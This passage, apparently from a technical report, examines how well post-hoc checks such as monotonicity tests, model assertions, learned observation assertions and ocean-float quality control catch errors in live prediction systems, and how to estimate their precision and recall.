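Clamping the inputs helped far more than the physics penalties, which increased the error when used alone but reduced it further when combined with clamping. Even then, all three networks had a larger squared error than a constant prediction of the average of the 50 measured times.

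A training penalty would be easy to compare directly with post-hoc correction on Afolayan and colleagues' trip-time network or Poudel and Kandel's fire network. If a rule is true, isotonic regression over a sweep of one input can't increase the average error of that sweep, and it removes every violation on the grid without retraining. A penalty should have to outperform this correction. It is likely to have the clearest advantage when several rules apply at once, as in the fire model, because the grid needed for a correction becomes very large.

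## Checks on systems in use and the errors they find

Researchers found most of the violations described so far by testing trained networks before anyone depended on them. An operator who runs a post-hoc check on a live system needs to know what share of the system's wrong predictions the check catches. Few published results give this figure.

Suppose a flood network makes 10,000 travel-time predictions in a month (the numbers in this example are invented). For each prediction, the software also runs the network at a slightly shallower depth and raises an alarm if the network predicts a longer trip at that depth. Somebody later finds out every true travel time and counts a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than 20%.

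| | Wrong | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No alarm | 310 | 9,590 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The violation rate is 1% (100 of 10,000), the precision is 90% (90 of 100), and the recall is 22.5% (90 of 400). The ten false alarms could occur even if the depth rule holds on every road, because the larger error may be in the shallower-depth prediction, which no user saw.

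The violation rate also depends on the tolerance. When Liu, Luu and colleagues tested one steering network in the laboratory, the rate fell from 37.8% to 0.4% as they raised the threshold (*Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*).

An operator who investigates every alarm learns only the top row of the table. The 90 justified alarms would mean a recall of 90% if the network had made 100 errors in total, but only 5% if it had made 1,800. The violation rate and the precision would be the same in both cases.

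To estimate the missing row, the operator can investigate a random sample of the predictions that raised no alarm. If 6 out of 200 turn out to be wrong, scaling up to all 9,900 gives about 297 missed errors and a recall of 23%. The estimate is rough, since the 95% range runs from about 110 to 636 missed errors, or a recall between 12% and 45%. Forgetting to scale up is a much worse mistake, because the operator would then divide the 90 errors that raised an alarm by the 96 confirmed errors and get a recall of 94%.

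### Checks on recorded video and sensor data

Kang and colleagues' rules for street video are part of a set of six, which they call model assertions. They ran all six on recorded data. The table breaks down the 88% to 100% precision given earlier, which they measured on 50 alarms per rule.

| Data | What raises an alarm | Alarms that pointed to a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | A face in the same position within a scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
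| Heart signals | The diagnosed rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Street video | A vehicle disappears and then reappears | 96% |
| Street video | A vehicle appears only for a moment | 88% |
| Street video and self-driving data | Three vehicle detections overlap heavily | 100% |
| Self-driving data | The laser scanner (LIDAR) and the camera disagree about a vehicle | 98% |

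For the two rules about vehicles that vanish or appear briefly, the remaining alarms came from mistakes in the software that matches vehicles between frames. If those mistakes count as errors too, both rules have 100% precision. With only 50 alarms per rule, however, the true precision could still be as low as 94% at 95% confidence.

These figures may not carry over to other data. The television footage came from a research lab that already knew those 50 hours to be problematic, and precision is higher when more of the outputs are wrong. For example, a check that catches half of all errors and flags 1% of correct outputs would raise 500 justified alarms and 90 false ones among 10,000 outputs with 1,000 errors, a precision of 85%. If only 100 of the outputs were wrong, the same check would raise 50 justified alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of 34%.

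Kang and colleagues did count every error in one set of labels, made by people rather than a network. They bought labels from Scale AI, a labelling company, for 1,000 random frames of the street video and checked all 469 labelled objects by hand. Thirty-two had the wrong type. A rule that an object must keep the same label from frame to frame caught four of them, a recall of 12.5% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 29%). The rule would not catch a van labelled as a car in every frame, which may explain some of the misses.

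Two years later, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) replaced hand-written thresholds with learned ones. Its software, Fixy, learns the usual size and speed of each type of object from existing labels. To find objects that human labellers missed, it takes a separate network's detections that match no human label and ranks them by how closely they behave like real objects over several frames, with the closest first. To find a network's errors, it reverses the ranking so that the least plausible detections come first.

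The researchers tried Fixy on 46 recorded scenes that the ride-hailing company Lyft had released for self-driving research. Professional labellers had missed at least one object in 32 of these scenes (70%). In all 32, Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates included a real error. Finding one error in a scene is easier than finding all of them. If a scene had 20 errors and a check had an independent 25% chance of catching each one, it would find at least one error 99.7% of the time.

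The Lyft scenes contained too many errors to count, so the researchers measured recall on a single 15-second scene from another dataset, which an exhaustive audit had found to lack labels for 24 objects. Fixy's top ten candidates for each type of object included 18 of them, a recall of 75%. Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), the research group's summary of the work, adds that this scene had already failed a manual check. The scene may therefore not be typical, and 24 objects is a small sample. Even if the misses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 53% to 90%.

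An audit can also miss errors. Fixy found a motorcycle, visible only briefly, that an earlier internal audit had overlooked. Recall measured against an incomplete audit is still accurate if the check finds the errors the audit missed at the same rate as those it caught. But errors that are hard for a person to see may also be hard for software to find, and then the measured recall is too high.

The precision figures show how much depends on the kind of error. Among the top ten candidates for overlooked objects in the Lyft scenes, 69% of Fixy's were real, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written consistency rule of the sort that Kang and colleagues had used. That is far below the 88% to 100% in the table above. When a network detects something that no person labelled, the network may be the one that is wrong, so the disagreement is weak evidence against the label. (Stanford DAWN's summary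 gives Fixy's precision on the Lyft data as 76% to 100%, but in the paper those figures belong to the other dataset.)

The researchers also used Fixy to look for the detection network's errors in five Lyft scenes, after removing everything caught by three of the hand-written rules, which had high precision. Of Fixy's top ten candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, or about 41 in all. In some of these errors, the detected object stayed in view without flickering, but its detected shape changed from frame to frame in ways that a real truck's would not.

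All of this evidence comes from recordings. Kang and colleagues write that they had not thoroughly evaluated their assertions in real-time systems, where the extra computation might delay a vehicle's reactions.

### A live navigation service

In *Metamorphic Testing of Navigation Software*, Brown, Zhou and Chow (2018) applied metamorphic tests to Google Maps through its mobile app, its graphical interface and the interface that other programs use to request routes. They found several real bugs.

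Segura and Zhou (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing 20 Years Later*, describe a case in which Google Maps returned a route of 4.3 miles (about 7 km) between two points two metres apart. The distance alone doesn't prove an error, since a wall or a central barrier can separate points that are close together. Segura and Zhou suggest that the service may have had trouble with trips that begin or end in a car park. The testers reported the case to Google, which was investigating the cause at the time.

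This result shows that metamorphic tests can find faults in a mature service with millions of users. It does not give the tests' recall, because nobody knows how many other faults the service had. The share of failed tests also would not equal the share of users with a bad route, because a tester looking for faults picks unusual trips, and one bug might affect a single car park or every car park in a country.

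The list of known errors can also be incomplete for software that has been used for a long time and tested heavily. Segura and Zhou recount that metamorphic tests exposed three unknown bugs in the Siemens suite, a set of seven small programs that several research groups had used for two decades to evaluate testing methods. Anyone who had measured a check's recall against the known bugs would have left these three out of the total.

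### Ocean floats and forecast submissions

Oceanographers have run monotonicity checks daily for many years. The international Argo programme uses drifting floats to measure temperature and salinity at a series of depths. Automatic tests screen each set of readings, called a profile, before it goes to forecasters, and experts review the data later, in "delayed mode". These checks apply to measurements rather than a network's predictions, but the rules have the same form.

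Argo's list of automatic tests at Coriolis, a French data centre, includes two such rules. One requires pressure to increase from each reading to the next as depth increases. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS) publishes software for this test that marks a reading as suspect if the pressure does not rise. A failed test points to a faulty pressure sensor, or to readings that are repeated or out of order.

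The other rule concerns density, this report's opening example of an ordering. NOAA's *List of Quality Control Tests Sorted by the Test Numbers* describes a version that compares the density at each point with that at the previous point. Oceanographers calculate density from temperature, salinity and pressure, so an inversion suggests that one of these readings is wrong but doesn't identify which. In 2011, Argo added a tolerance of 0.03 kg per cubic metre, about 0.003% of the density of seawater, to its density test. This keeps the test sensitive but allows tiny inversions that could come from measurement noise or real mixing. Readings from a salinity sensor that reads slightly too high at every depth would still pass.

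Argo data get a later, delayed-mode review whether or not they raised an alarm, which most live systems lack. Wedd, Stringer and Haines, in *Argo Real-Time Quality Control Intercomparison*, used this review to assess the automatic checks of four centres: Coriolis and one national centre each in Britain, the United States and Australia. They found that the four systems were similarly good at identifying faulty profiles in data from 2007 to 2011. Each system combines many tests, so this result doesn't show how much the pressure and density rules contribute. The review may also be biased. If the reviewers can see which readings the automatic tests flagged, they may examine those more carefully and miss more of the errors that the tests missed.

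Good, Mills and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of automatic quality control checks for ocean temperature profiles*, evaluated 60 individual checks on three reference datasets that experts had already certified for quality. For each check they measured the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate, which is the share of good data that the check flags. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In the table of 10,000 predictions, the false positive rate is 10 out of 9,600, or about 0.1%, while 10% of the alarms are false.

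A forecast hub, which collects forecasts from many teams in a common format, can reject any submitted file in which a lower percentile exceeds a higher one. This catches columns in the wrong order, typing errors and models whose percentiles cross. But a team that sorts its percentiles before submission will always pass, however poor the original forecasts were. The number of rejected files would therefore reflect how teams prepare their files as much as how good their models are.

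### Errors that people notice first

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of silent errors in one system in daily use. The system is a personal assistant built on language models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

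A person reading the output found about 70% of the errors, for example by noticing that a daily summary looked shallow. The system's 4,286 software tests found almost none. In one incident, a logging fault stored an error page in place of news. The language model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system raised no alert. A flood network could fail similarly if a depth sensor sent an error code of 999 and the software read it as 999 mm of water.

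The 70% is easy to misread because Wu recorded only incidents in which all the automatic indicators had stayed green for a time, which excludes any error that a test caught immediately. The near-zero figure for tests is largely a result of that choice and does not measure the share of all errors that the tests catch. The record also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, which overstates how well human readers find errors. It covers only one system, whose owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

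Numbers are also harder to judge by eye than text. A reader who knows the industry may recognise an invented crisis, but a predicted travel-time inflation of 1.9 on a flooded road looks as plausible as 2.3. Someone reading these predictions would probably notice a smaller share of the errors than Wu did, unless the display showed predictions for several water depths side by side.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, then tried to automate the reading. The new software first applies five fixed rules, each based on past incidents, such as error codes appearing in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote the passage that shows the fault. Software discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the text.

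| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known faults, which the rules were written to catch | 6 of 6 caught |
| Sound texts | 0 of 4 flagged |
| New kinds of fault | 0 of 4 caught |
| 12 days in live use | No alarms |

The perfect score on known faults shows that the rules work as written, since Wu derived them from those incidents. The score of zero on new faults is more informative about future errors, though four cases are very few. Even a check with 50% recall would miss all four about 6% of the time. Wu reports the precision in live use as undefined because there were no alarms. The recall there is also unknown, because the assistant may have made no such errors during the 12 days or the software may have missed them.

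Of 24 incidents that Wu labelled, 16 left nothing in the messages to the user that a reader could have recognised as false. Some involved a job that had never started or a process that had died. The equivalent for a flood network would be software that stopped producing predictions for a road altogether. A monotonicity check would miss this failure because it needs two predictions to compare.

### When a check raises no alarms

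A check can also report no errors because it is broken. In the first study, Wu mentions 67 checks that had run for months on empty text and so tested nothing. The automated reader also had ten silent failures during development. In one, Wu had switched it from trial mode to full operation, but its connection to the rest of the system did nothing.

Wu breaks the system on purpose to see whether the alarm sounds, and also disables each rule in turn to confirm that the fault it guards against then goes undetected. For a depth check, the operator could feed in the sequence 1.0, 2.3, 1.9, 6.0 once a day and confirm that the alarm reaches a person. This takes little effort and tests every step from the comparison to the message. The test sequence should follow the same route as real predictions, because a test that calls the comparison directly would not reveal a broken connection.

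A monotonicity check should find no violations in a network that is monotone by construction. FICO's *Trusted AI* describes such networks for credit scoring, where lenders have to explain their decisions. Designers choose the direction in which each input may move the score, and training restricts the signs of the weights to match. For example, a higher ratio of payment to balance can only improve the score. FICO does not report how many applicants an unconstrained network would have scored in the wrong direction, or how many wrong lending decisions the constraint prevented. Running an unconstrained network on the same applications and following up the cases where the two networks disagree would give a useful count.

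### Measuring recall on flooded roads

None of the studies above measures how many errors a check catches in a flood or travel-time predictor that people are using. To measure this, an operator would have to log every prediction and alarm during a flood, then obtain true travel times for a random sample of roads, including roads with no alarm.

The sample would have to be large. If 5% of the unflagged predictions are wrong, timing vehicles on 1,000 of those roads would find about 50 errors, and the estimated number of missed errors would still be uncertain by about ±28%. Few operators could collect that many timings in one storm. They could combine timings from several storms, but only if they did not retrain the network between storms.

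Random sampling is the harder requirement. Tracking data from buses, taxis or delivery vans would be cheap, but they would include few timings from the deepest water, so they would mostly show how well the check works in shallow floods. The operator could instead report recall separately for each range of depths and say that recall is unknown for the deepest.

An easier substitute is to plant errors: the operator takes roads with known travel times, alters some of the predictions and counts how many of the alterations raise an alarm. The result depends heavily on which errors the operator plants. Suppose the true inflation is 2.1 at 100 mm and 7.0 at 200 mm, the network predicts both correctly, and the check compares only these two depths. Cutting the prediction at 200 mm by 80% gives 1.4, which raises an alarm, but halving it gives 3.5, which does not. Measured recall would therefore be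 100% if every planted error were of the first kind and zero if every one were of the second. To choose a realistic mixture, the operator would need some measured errors from real floods.
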